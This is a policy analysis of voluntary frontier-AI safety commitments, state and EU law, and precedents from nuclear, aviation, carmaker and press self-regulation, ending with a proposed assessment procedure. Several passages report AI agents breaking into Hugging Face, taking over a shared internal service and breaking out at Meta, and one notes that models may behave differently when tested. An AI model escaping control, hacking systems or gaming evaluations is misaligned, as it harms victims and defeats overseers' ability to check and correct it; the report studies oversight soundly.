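| Unverifiability | Duties to disclose and to admit outside evaluators | Published frameworks and incident reports; compulsory outside evaluation only in Illinois and, with exceptions, under the EU code |
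| Breach | Penalties | Fines in California, New York and the EU |
| Inadequacy | Standards set by someone other than the company | Little in California and New York, where companies choose their own thresholds |
| Erosion | Limits on weakening a promise | In California, a duty to publish changes and reasons, but no need for approval |
| Incomplete coverage | Rules for every developer whose models could cause the harm | Rules for developers above certain sizes |
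| No added effect | Requirements that go beyond current practice | Little, because the laws largely copy current practice |

A law provides better coverage than a pledge, but it can still leave gaps. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed only three such models, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. That is probably an undercount, since developers rarely disclose how much computing they use, and Anthropic has also written a framework to comply with the law. But a developer that finds a way to train a dangerous model with less computing could fall outside the law. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and its officials can also designate models below it that they consider risky.

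Inadequacy is the hardest failure for law to fix, because legislators don't know what a good standard would be. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests starting with broad principles, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, and replacing them with more specific rules as knowledge improves. It recommends that regulators and outside experts closely monitor companies' compliance in the meantime, and that governments urgently hire people with the necessary skills. This approach assumes that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that regulators are better at judging those practices than at writing detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues accept that stricter rules might be preferable if these assumptions are wrong.

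California's SB 53 gives AI companies flexibility, but the state's oversight is not yet strong enough. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to putting the law into practice, presents it as a way to produce evidence for later policies, with companies designing their own safeguards and the state checking what they report. The guide also concludes that California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

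### The law and the Hugging Face attack

The most important incident of 2026 showed the limits of SB 53, California's AI safety law. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the state's position was that the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. This is probably because SB 53 makes a loss of control reportable only if it causes death or injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It defines catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than stealing code from one company.

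Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that Meta also disclosed a breakout soon afterwards, and that none of the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta triggered the law. The public learned about them because the companies and a victim chose to disclose them. In this case, voluntary disclosure worked better than the legal duty. This gap is a serious weakness in a law whose main purpose is to produce evidence, though a legislature can fix it by changing a definition. The EU code already lists serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents and requires companies to report them within five days. It is less clear whether the EU's duties would cover a model still in testing.

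In August OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models in training and evaluation. Developers would have to watch for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but not the takeover of OpenAI's own systems discovered a week earlier, because the takeover involved no other organisation. OpenAI also asked for stronger protections against models that get around a developer's internal controls, which might cover the takeover.

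The incidents also seem to have changed what legislators are willing to propose. On December 7, California legislators introduced several bills that go well beyond SB 53. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that lawmakers want independent auditors stationed inside frontier companies. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026) describes a more aggressive bill, SB 27, which would limit the share of computing power that companies use for AI research, require minimum spending on safety and delay the use of new models for AI research. Mowshowitz supports the bill but says that a year earlier it would have been far outside the range of acceptable opinion. None of these bills is law, and they could be narrowed, as SB 1047 was.

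Even the sponsors of existing state AI safety laws doubt that legislation can move fast enough. In September 2026, sponsors from California, New York and Illinois called on frontier developers to negotiate a shared limit on the pace of development that outsiders could verify. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) says coordinated actions of this kind are "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing" a catastrophe, but should not replace government action. This position is consistent, because a voluntary agreement can be the best measure available this year even if a law would be better once it existed.

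### Does legal force make promises thinner?

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less, as it did with website privacy policies in the 1990s. SB 53 reduces the problem by making every large developer publish a framework, but companies still have a lot of freedom over how demanding their frameworks are.

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to comply with SB 53, promises less than its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. This is what one would expect if companies promise less when their promises are legally binding. A company's lawyers are likely to remove from a binding document anything the law doesn't require, because the company could be fined for breaking each extra promise.

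Anthropic says the documents have different purposes. The compliance framework explains how the company meets its legal duties and draws on practices it had followed for years. The scaling policy sets out what Anthropic thinks best practice should be, including where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. This explanation is reasonable, because a company would probably publish fewer ambitions if they all became enforceable, and other companies and legislators would then have less to copy.

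The drawback of this separation is that Anthropic can change the more ambitious document more freely. In February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause, it was amending the voluntary policy. But SB 53 would not have prevented the change even if Anthropic had used the scaling policy as its legal framework. The law would only have required Anthropic to publish and explain the new version within 30 days.

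One company's documents can't show whether SB 53 led developers to promise less in their frameworks. Anthropic's scaling policy is older than the law, and the company justified weakening it by citing competition, not legal risk. Comparing other developers' frameworks before and after January 2026 would give better evidence. If several developers moved specific promises out of the documents the law covers, that would be strong evidence that the law had this effect. Legislators could limit the effect by specifying the minimum a framework must promise.

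### Aviation and nuclear power

Aviation and nuclear power are the best examples of dangerous industries that can regulate themselves. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) concludes that groups that the industries set up were key to making both safer.

The best-known of these groups is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American utilities founded it after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 to police safety at one another's plants. In a 2020 strategy, INPO set a ten-year goal of halving the number of events that could be precursors to something more serious. In ANS's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), an interview in a nuclear industry publication, INPO's representative says the industry has beaten its target every year. This is INPO's own account, but the target is sensible because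 warning signs can be counted before an accident happens.

INPO differs from Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, in ways that probably matter. Nuclear operators share some of the cost of one another's accidents, which gives them a reason to press each other for repairs. The American government once promised to cover part of the damage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that the government phased this out and had the industry pool more of the risk because it was concerned that firms expecting public help would take less care. An operator that ignores its peers also has to deal with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can order it to shut a reactor down.

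Weaker competition probably helped too. When the utilities founded INPO, most had a monopoly in their area, so they could close a plant for repairs without losing customers to a rival. A frontier AI developer that delays a model may well lose customers, staff and investors.

It is hard to say how much INPO improved nuclear safety, because the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and no comparable group of American plants stayed outside both systems. The model also depends on companies joining, and Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that several nuclear startups are balking at membership. The industry founded INPO after a serious accident, so it is a weak precedent for an industry organising itself before one.

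Aviation safety depends even more on law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) attributes the safety of scheduled flights in rich countries to many overlapping protections, including official approval of new designs, mandatory accident reporting, publicly funded research and sometimes criminal charges. American regulators had let Boeing certify parts of its own aircraft. After two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people, Congress passed a law in 2020 that limited self-certification and strengthened protection for whistleblowers.

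The two industries are therefore good evidence that self-regulation can add to safety alongside a strong regulator, but not that it can replace one. Frontier AI shares some of their features. It has few leading companies, an accident at one would probably damage all of them, and they already have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. But no American regulator has to approve a frontier model before release, and the developers don't insure one another.

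### Self-regulation, private regulators or the state

People who disagree about legislation often have different failures in mind. Londono welcomes the Joint Commitment as a path towards a self-regulatory standard but thinks it leaves important questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. One of these is who will write the standard. Beckedahl (2026) reports in *KI-Weltuntergang wird durch moralisch-bindende Selbstregulierung verhindert* that the signatories plan to set the standards for their controls and audits among themselves, at regular meetings. This could make the audits comparable across companies, but it could also repeat the experience of Canada's food industry, whose members wrote the nutrition criteria for their own advertising.

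Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of America's telecommunications regulator who now writes for the Brookings Institution, objects to this freedom. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), he criticises the accord for letting companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. He argues in *The empty national AI policy framework* that "Power does not regulate itself", so democratic institutions should write the rules. This argument concerns legitimacy as well as safety, and evidence about compliance could not settle the question of legitimacy. If Wheeler is right, even a code that companies followed perfectly would be unsatisfactory, because the public would have had no say in it.

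At the G7 summit in June 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a compromise in the form of a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. An outside standard is the right kind of remedy for inadequate promises, but it wouldn't deal with breach or incomplete coverage unless someone had the power to enforce it. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) therefore recommends accepting the offer only if governments and civil society take part and compliance is compulsory. It cites the international rules on bank capital, which national regulators enforce, as an example. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) likewise concludes that the Joint Commitment needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

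Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later joined OpenAI, doubts that a central regulator could keep up with AI. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that the government license several private bodies to certify developers. Developers that opted in would have to meet a higher standard of care than the law normally requires, and in return they would be protected from lawsuits over harm that their customers cause by misusing their models. The private bodies would compete on cost and methods, and the government would oversee them.

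Ball's plan would let outsiders verify what developers do and would reward companies for joining. It also sensibly favours regulating whole companies instead of individual models, which would cover models that only a company's own staff use. But a reckless developer could stay out, and certifiers competing for customers have a reason to be lenient, though Ball includes safeguards against this. The legal protection offered as a reward also covers only misuse by customers. No customer was involved in the Hugging Face attack, so this protection would give companies little reason to accept stricter oversight of internal tests.

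Peter Wildeford, who writes about AI policy, sees voluntary commitments as a normal stage on the way to law. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, he argues that companies first work out which practices are feasible, the best practices spread, and legislators can then make them compulsory if too few companies follow them. This is how airlines' voluntary standards became the basis for official aviation rules. Commitments can also gain legal force without a new law. Courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do, so a widely adopted safety practice can become the standard everyone has to meet.

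Negligence law has limits when the harm is very large, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a developer worth $50 billion caused $400 billion of damage, it could pay for at most an eighth of it. Wildeford himself doubts that the usual path from promise to law will be quick enough. Aviation had decades to develop its rules and could learn from crashes, whereas AI is changing much faster and the worst accidents might leave no chance to learn. He concludes that governments may have to step in earlier than usual and accept that some rules will be badly judged. RAND, a research organisation that reviewed seven American security regimes, doubts that self-regulation is adequate for AI security, but warns that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and keep small firms out of the market.

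In December 2026, Microsoft went further than most companies by calling for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It argues that these models have the least understood risks, and that governments have expertise and sensitive data that companies lack. Mandatory testing would address both the inadequacy of voluntary commitments and the difficulty of verifying them, because someone other than the developer would run the tests. It would work only if the government could hire enough skilled testers and had the power to stop a release after a bad result. Microsoft accepts both points, and calls for public investment in testing and legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities.

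The American government has intervened in these decisions even without a federal law. In June 2026 the White House set up voluntary testing before release, and the same month it used export controls to block foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* calls this an opaque and unchecked use of power. It proposes a federal law covering only cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, along with limits on the government's use of export controls. Companies that distrust regulation may therefore have a reason to want a law, since they could then know in advance what the government can make them do.

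## What procedure could turn the evidence into a verdict?

People can argue indefinitely about whether a voluntary commitment has failed unless someone has to reach a verdict by a known date. Governments have set such dates and tests for other industries, with mixed success, mostly because it is easier to design a test than to make anyone act on the result.

### The American test for product standards

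The Consumer Product Safety Commission, the American regulator for household goods, oversees many products that already have safety standards written by industry bodies. Since 1981 the Consumer Product Safety Act has required the commission to rely on a voluntary standard whenever following it would "eliminate or adequately reduce the risk of injury" and substantial compliance is likely. To replace a standard that companies have adopted, the commission must find that at least one of these conditions is not met. It must also find that the benefits of its own rule are reasonable in relation to the costs, and that a less burdensome rule would not be enough.

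The regulator therefore has the burden of proof, but it has to prove only one of the two conditions. The condition on risk covers one of the six kinds of failure, inadequacy. The condition on compliance covers two more, breach and incomplete coverage, because a dangerous product counts against the standard whether its maker broke a promise or never made one. The commission doesn't have to work out whether the standard changed anyone's behaviour, a question that took researchers a long time to answer for the chemical industry.

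The commission applied this test to dressers, which can tip over and crush small children. Under the 2019 version of the industry's standard, testers put a 50-pound weight, about as heavy as a five-year-old, on one open drawer while the other drawers were closed and empty. Real accidents often involve several open drawers full of clothes, a carpet that tilts the dresser forward, and a child who is climbing or pulling, so a dresser could pass the test and still fall on a child. In November 2022 the commission found the standard inadequate and issued a mandatory one, without having to show that any manufacturer had cheated. The next month Congress passed a law on the same problem. In 2023 the commission replaced its rule with a new, much stricter version of the industry's standard and made it mandatory.

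The commission had formally begun work on the rule in November 2017, so the verdict took five years. Part of the delay comes from having to show companies the evidence and answer their objections, but a court can overturn a rule if the commission skips this step. In 2023 a federal appeals court threw out the commission's rule on custom window blind cords, partly because the commission had not let manufacturers see the incident data behind it.

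### Minimum numbers in the European Union

American law doesn't specify how much compliance is "substantial". The European Union was more precise about the voluntary agreements that an industry can offer in place of a regulation on the environmental design of products. In Recommendation 2016/2125, the European Commission advised that signatories should account for at least 80% of the units sold, and that at least 90% of each signatory's units should meet the agreed requirements. An independent inspector checks compliance. If an agreement falls short, the Commission can stop recognising it and propose a regulation.

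An industry can meet both thresholds while only 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the units on the market comply. That may be tolerable for printers, because each efficient printer saves some electricity even if others waste it. The same thresholds would be dangerous where a single AI developer could cause the harm. A company with 3% of the market could stay outside the agreement, and a signatory could exempt its most dangerous model, while the agreement still met both thresholds. Frontier AI needs fixed numbers too, but they should apply to each developer near the frontier and to each of its most capable models.

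### The carmakers' promise

In 1998 the European carmakers' association promised that its members' new cars would emit an average of no more than 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, about a quarter less than in 1995. Japanese and Korean carmakers promised the same for 2009. The promises had a baseline, a numerical target and a deadline, and the European Commission monitored progress each year.

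The Commission could see before 2008 that the carmakers were likely to miss the target. Between 1995 and 2004 the European carmakers' average fell from about 185 grams to 161, or 2.7 grams a year. To reach 140 by 2008, it had to fall by more than 5 grams a year, about twice as fast. In February 2007 the Commission concluded that the voluntary approach had not worked well enough and said it would propose a law. The average for all new cars in the EU was still about 154 grams in 2008.

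The law followed in April 2009. It set a target of 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015, with fines for every gram a manufacturer went over its own limit. The Commission had warned from the beginning that it would propose legislation if the carmakers failed, but nobody had prepared a law that could take effect immediately, and the first binding year came fourteen years after the promise.

The law also shows how companies can game an indicator. By 2015 the official average had fallen to about 120 grams, well below the limit, but the figure came from a laboratory test, and carmakers had become very good at preparing cars for it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that cars emitted about 9% more on the road than in the test in 2001 and 42% more in 2015. The official average fell 29% over that period, from about 170 grams to 120. With each year's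 gap added, the average fell only 8%, from about 185 grams to 170.

### The trial of the British press

The clearest case of a government ignoring a verdict it had asked for comes from Britain. In 1990 a government committee on press intrusion into private lives, chaired by the barrister David Calcutt, recommended giving newspapers 18 months to show that they could regulate themselves. If they could not, a tribunal established by law would follow. The government accepted the trial, and newspapers set up the Press Complaints Commission, which started work in January 1991.

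Calcutt reviewed the Press Complaints Commission himself and reported in January 1993 that it was not an effective regulator and was not independent enough of the industry. He recommended the tribunal, but the government didn't create one and formally rejected the idea in 1995. The Commission lasted until 2014, when it closed after a scandal over newspapers hacking people's phones.

The government had a respectable reason to hesitate, since a tribunal with legal power over newspapers could threaten press freedom. But it knew this when it agreed to the trial in 1990. If it was never going to accept a tribunal, it should have chosen a consequence it could accept, such as a right for victims to sue. Instead, newspapers learned that they could fail the trial without losing anything.

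### How a threat makes a code stronger

Companies often adopt a code to prevent a law, so the strength of the code depends on how likely the law seems. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modeled this idea mathematically in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. In their model, citizens can campaign for a law, but campaigning takes time and money. Companies can prevent the campaign by voluntarily doing enough that citizens no longer find it worthwhile.

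A simplified version shows how this works. Let V be the value of the law to citizens, x the value of the voluntary code, k the cost of a campaign and q the chance that it succeeds. If the law would replace the code, citizens campaign when

q(V − x) > k.

Companies can therefore prevent a campaign by offering a code worth at least

x = V − k/q.

Suppose the law is worth $10 billion to citizens and campaigning for it costs them $2 billion. If the campaign would certainly succeed, companies must offer a code worth $8 billion to prevent it. If the campaign has an even chance of success, a code worth $6 billion is enough. If the chance is one in five, citizens won't campaign even if companies offer nothing.

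Maxwell and colleagues also found evidence for this in American data. Companies cut toxic emissions faster in states where more people belonged to conservation groups and regulation was therefore presumably more likely.

In the model, a code that prevents a law can benefit everyone, because citizens avoid the cost of a campaign and companies avoid a stricter rule. But this depends on citizens knowing what the code is worth. If they can't verify it, companies can prevent a $10 billion law with a code that appears to be worth $8 billion but is worth only $1 billion. The threat of a law also has to last, because companies have less reason to keep a costly promise once legislators lose interest.

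The threat of federal regulation was weak when AI developers signed the Joint Commitment. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Duball adds that the House Speaker called consensus on legislation "elusive". California's new bills and lawsuits are more credible threats. For example, OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, whose plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. But people can usually sue only after somebody has been harmed.

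### Monitoring matters as much as threats

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel studied American industrial plants that had promised the EPA to monitor themselves and report their own violations. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators often inspected them and their competitors, but less likely if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions. One possible reason is that a company that promises only to escape a penalty has little interest in doing more than the minimum.

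Plants with poor records were also less likely to follow through. An earlier paper, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008), found that, on average, plants that promised to police themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. It found strong evidence of this among plants with clean records but none among those with worse records. Regulators seem to have recognised the difference, because they later inspected the clean plants less often but did not significantly reduce their scrutiny of the others.

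These studies concern promises to obey existing environmental laws, which regulators were already enforcing. Much less law backs frontier developers' promises, so the results may not fully apply to them. They still suggest that a government should inspect every developer regularly and set out the consequences of failure in general rules. Threatening one reluctant company until it signs is likely to get a signature but little change in what the company does.

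### A procedure for frontier AI

A government, or an independent group with the companies' cooperation, could combine the useful parts of these precedents in six steps:

1. Write down what each company has promised, what evidence would show that it kept the promise, and the date on which someone will check.
2. Appoint an assessor whom the companies neither choose nor pay, with access to their records, staff and internal models.
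3. State how strong the evidence must be for each kind of finding.
4. Send each company a draft of the findings, give it three weeks to reply, and publish the reply with the verdict.
5. Attach a consequence to each finding in advance.
6. Set the date of the next review.

The European carmakers' promise had the first of these, and the trial of the British press had a reviewer and a date. Neither had an automatic consequence.

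The third step should require clear and convincing evidence to find that a named company broke its word, and less to find that outsiders can't verify a promise. The standard for restricting releases should depend on the probability at which the law's expected benefits would equal its expected harms.

A right of reply protects companies from an assessor's mistakes and can also produce the missing facts. In the dispute over Deep Think, for example, Google could have given an assessor the dates of its safety tests within a day. The reply period has to be short, because a developer may release another model while people are still arguing about the last one.

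### Designing the backstop

A backstop is a law or rule prepared in advance that takes effect if the voluntary code fails. Preparing it early shortens the wait for a law after the code fails. If the risk of catastrophe is 2% a year, cutting that wait from three years to three months lowers the risk during the wait from about 5.9% to 0.5%.

Congress has used a similar device for medical privacy. A 1996 law gave Congress three years to pass detailed rules on health records and required the health department to write them if Congress failed. Congress missed the deadline in August 1999, and the department issued its rules in December 2000. This design is useful because doing nothing led to regulation, whereas in Britain self-regulation continued when the government did nothing after Calcutt's review.

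Congress could pass a frontier AI law now that takes effect if a public official finds that the commitments have failed. American courts have long accepted conditional laws. In 1892 the Supreme Court upheld a tariff law under which certain duties applied once the president found that another country was treating American goods unfairly. Congress probably couldn't let a private auditor trigger the law, because courts restrict the transfer of government powers to private bodies. The auditor would have to report its findings to an official, who would decide.

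The backstop should also be proportionate. A company publishing its roadmap a week late shouldn't trigger licensing for the whole industry, and if that were the only consequence, officials would avoid finding any breach. A series of smaller consequences is more believable. If outsiders couldn't verify a promise, companies would have to disclose specific records. If outside audits were too narrow, a public body would choose the auditors and set their scope. If a developer kept training or using a model after serious warnings, the government could order it to stop until an assessor had checked the safeguards.

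Each of these rules could expire after two or three years unless legislators renewed it. People who worry that a bad early law will last for decades would find such rules easier to accept. But an expiry date also gives companies a reason to behave well only until the rule lapses, so the next review should come before then.

### Who should decide?

The White House task force that agreed on the Joint Commitment's dates is an obvious candidate to judge whether companies meet them. It has contact with all six companies and is willing to warn them publicly. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". If the 120 days began in mid-October, they end in mid-February 2027, shortly after the companies' last deadline.

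But the task force helped to negotiate the arrangement, so a verdict of failure would also reflect badly on its own work. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes its job as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Such a body may find it easier to agree that a company has hired an auditor than that the audit was too weak.

A technical agency could be more detached. CAISSI, the government's centre for testing AI models, belongs to the Commerce Department and is formally independent. But PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about that independence. President Trump also plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The board's ability to reach an unwelcome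 verdict would depend on who appoints its members, whether the president can dismiss them, and whether it can publish without permission.

It would be safer to separate the finding from the decision. An assessor outside the White House would establish the facts and publish them. GAO could do this if it hired enough technical staff or worked with organisations such as METR. Elected officials would then decide what to do, because that choice also depends on costs and values, which evidence about compliance can't settle.

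Elected officials should be able to overrule the assessor, but only openly. For example, the president could have 60 days to suspend the backstop by publishing reasons, and Congress could vote to restore it. An override may be justified, since the assessor may be wrong or the prepared law may be outdated. But a verdict shouldn't lapse just because nobody responds to it. In the American dispute over website privacy, a new FTC chairman was free to drop his predecessor's call for a law without showing that the surveys behind it were wrong.

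### Keeping the indicators honest

Once a verdict depends on an indicator, companies have a reason to improve the indicator in whatever way is easiest. Carmakers did this within the rules when they prepared cars for laboratory tests. Volkswagen went further and installed software that turned up the pollution controls when it detected an emissions test. American regulators exposed this in 2015. Unlike a car, an AI model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the company intending it.

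An assessor can make gaming harder by keeping some tests secret, changing them regularly and checking the results against actual use. It could also choose a few internal projects at random and examine their logs, since tidying up every project in case it is picked is much harder for a company than preparing for a known test on a known day.

The assessor should treat a reported near miss as a sign that monitoring works, and one that the company hid or failed to investigate as evidence of failure, so that companies keep looking for incidents. The assessor should also publish the general standard for its tests and keep only the specific questions secret, because a company can't fix its model before a test if it doesn't know the criteria.

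### When only some companies fail

The six signatories of the Joint Commitment now have five dated promises each, or 30 in all. If they keep 28, their compliance rate will be high, at 93%. It will be the same whether two companies each published a roadmap a few days late or one company has neither an internal team nor an outside auditor, and so has nobody watching its models.

The assessor should therefore give a separate verdict on each company and promise, and then a verdict on the whole arrangement. The whole arrangement should be judged a failure if even one company near the frontier has a serious gap that neither its peers nor the government corrects within a fixed time, say 60 days. The remedy can still be narrow. If five companies have sound audits and the sixth refuses one, a law that makes audits compulsory would change very little for the five.

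### The first deadlines

The White House announced the dates after a meeting with the companies on December 3, 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes its statement, and Stan lists the resulting deadlines. Three fall on December 31 and two on January 31. An assessor could judge them as follows:

| Promise | Breach | Kept, but inadequate | Signs of success |
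|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team to monitor model safety, by December 31 | No team exists | The team can't see internal-only models or stop a dangerous test | The team finds problems, and the company fixes them |
| External auditor, by December 31 | The company hasn't hired one | The contract leaves out the riskiest models or has no end date | The auditor has wide access, a deadline and the right to publish |
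| Roadmap and timeline for technical controls, by December 31 | The company announces nothing | The roadmap has no date for finishing the controls | Outsiders can check each step as it falls due |
| Minimum internal standards for the controls, by January 31 | No standards are in place | The standards would have allowed the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack | The standards would have stopped those tests in time |
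| Independent board committee reviews compliance, by January 31 | The company made no real attempt to hold the meeting | The committee meets but sees no findings from the auditor | The committee sees bad news and makes managers act on it |

The board review is the weakest of the five, because each company only "will aim" to hold it. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the committees must meet by December 31, but the White House statement's wording is softer. A company that tried to arrange a meeting and failed could say it kept this promise. It would still have to set up the committee eventually, because the September text calls for one.

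Another weakness is that, as Faisal notes, nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the controls must cover, and there is no deadline for implementing the full safeguards. The companies will write the minimum standards themselves. An assessor could test those standards against known incidents, as the table suggests. For example, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests in July two days after finding that agents had taken over a shared service. If a company's new standards would still let a similar test continue, they are inadequate.

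Meeting the deadlines also doesn't show that the Joint Commitment changed anything. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) points out that the six companies had already adopted several of its practices. OpenAI and Anthropic were both working with outside evaluators before the December meeting. An assessor should record when each team and contract began, and credit the Joint Commitment only for what is new. Hiring an outside evaluator would be better evidence of an effect at a company that had none before September.

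### What hiring an auditor proves

The December deadline covers only the hiring of an auditor, and the audit still has no end date. The companies' minimum standards aren't due until a month later, so an auditor who starts in early January may have no agreed standards to audit against. The board committee is supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due, probably before it has any audit results.

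The quality of the audits could also vary widely. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, observes that the Joint Commitment doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could have the firm that designed its controls examine a single product, while another could give a team of specialists access to everything, and both would meet the deadline. Desai's own firm sells this kind of assessment, so she has a commercial interest in stricter qualifications, but anyone can confirm the gap by reading the text.

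Toffel and Short explain that such an easy step is uninformative because a promise or gesture separates good companies from bad ones only if it is "too costly to fake". They mention an EPA waste programme that companies could join by filling in a short online form, at no further expense, so membership of such a programme reveals almost nothing about a company.

The same reasoning applies to audit contracts. Suppose hiring an auditor earns a developer $10 million in goodwill. A contract for a narrow, confidential audit costs $2 million, so careful and careless developers both sign one. If the contract instead lets the auditor publish whatever it finds, it might cost a careful developer $3 million in total, but a careless one could expect to lose $30 million in sales and lawsuits. Only the careful developer would sign. The terms of the contract are therefore much better evidence of care than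 its existence, and companies could publish those terms without revealing anything about their models.

An assessor who looked only at the dates could easily get the verdict backwards. Suppose Larch, the hypothetical developer, had signed the Joint Commitment. On December 30 it hires a firm to examine its public chatbot, with no access to internal models and no date for a report. It meets the other four deadlines just as superficially, and its board committee spends an hour listening to Larch's own staff. A rival hires its auditor late, on January 12, after negotiating over access. The rival's contract covers internal models, requires a report by June 30 and lets the auditor publish its main conclusions.

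Larch has kept all five promises, and the rival has broken one. But Larch's audit is inadequate because it leaves out the kind of model that attacked Hugging Face. The assessor should record the rival's breach, note that it lasted twelve days and had no known effect on safety, and wait for the June report. The assessor should also give Larch until the end of March to widen the contract. If Larch refuses, the backstop should let a public body choose the auditor and set the scope of the audit.
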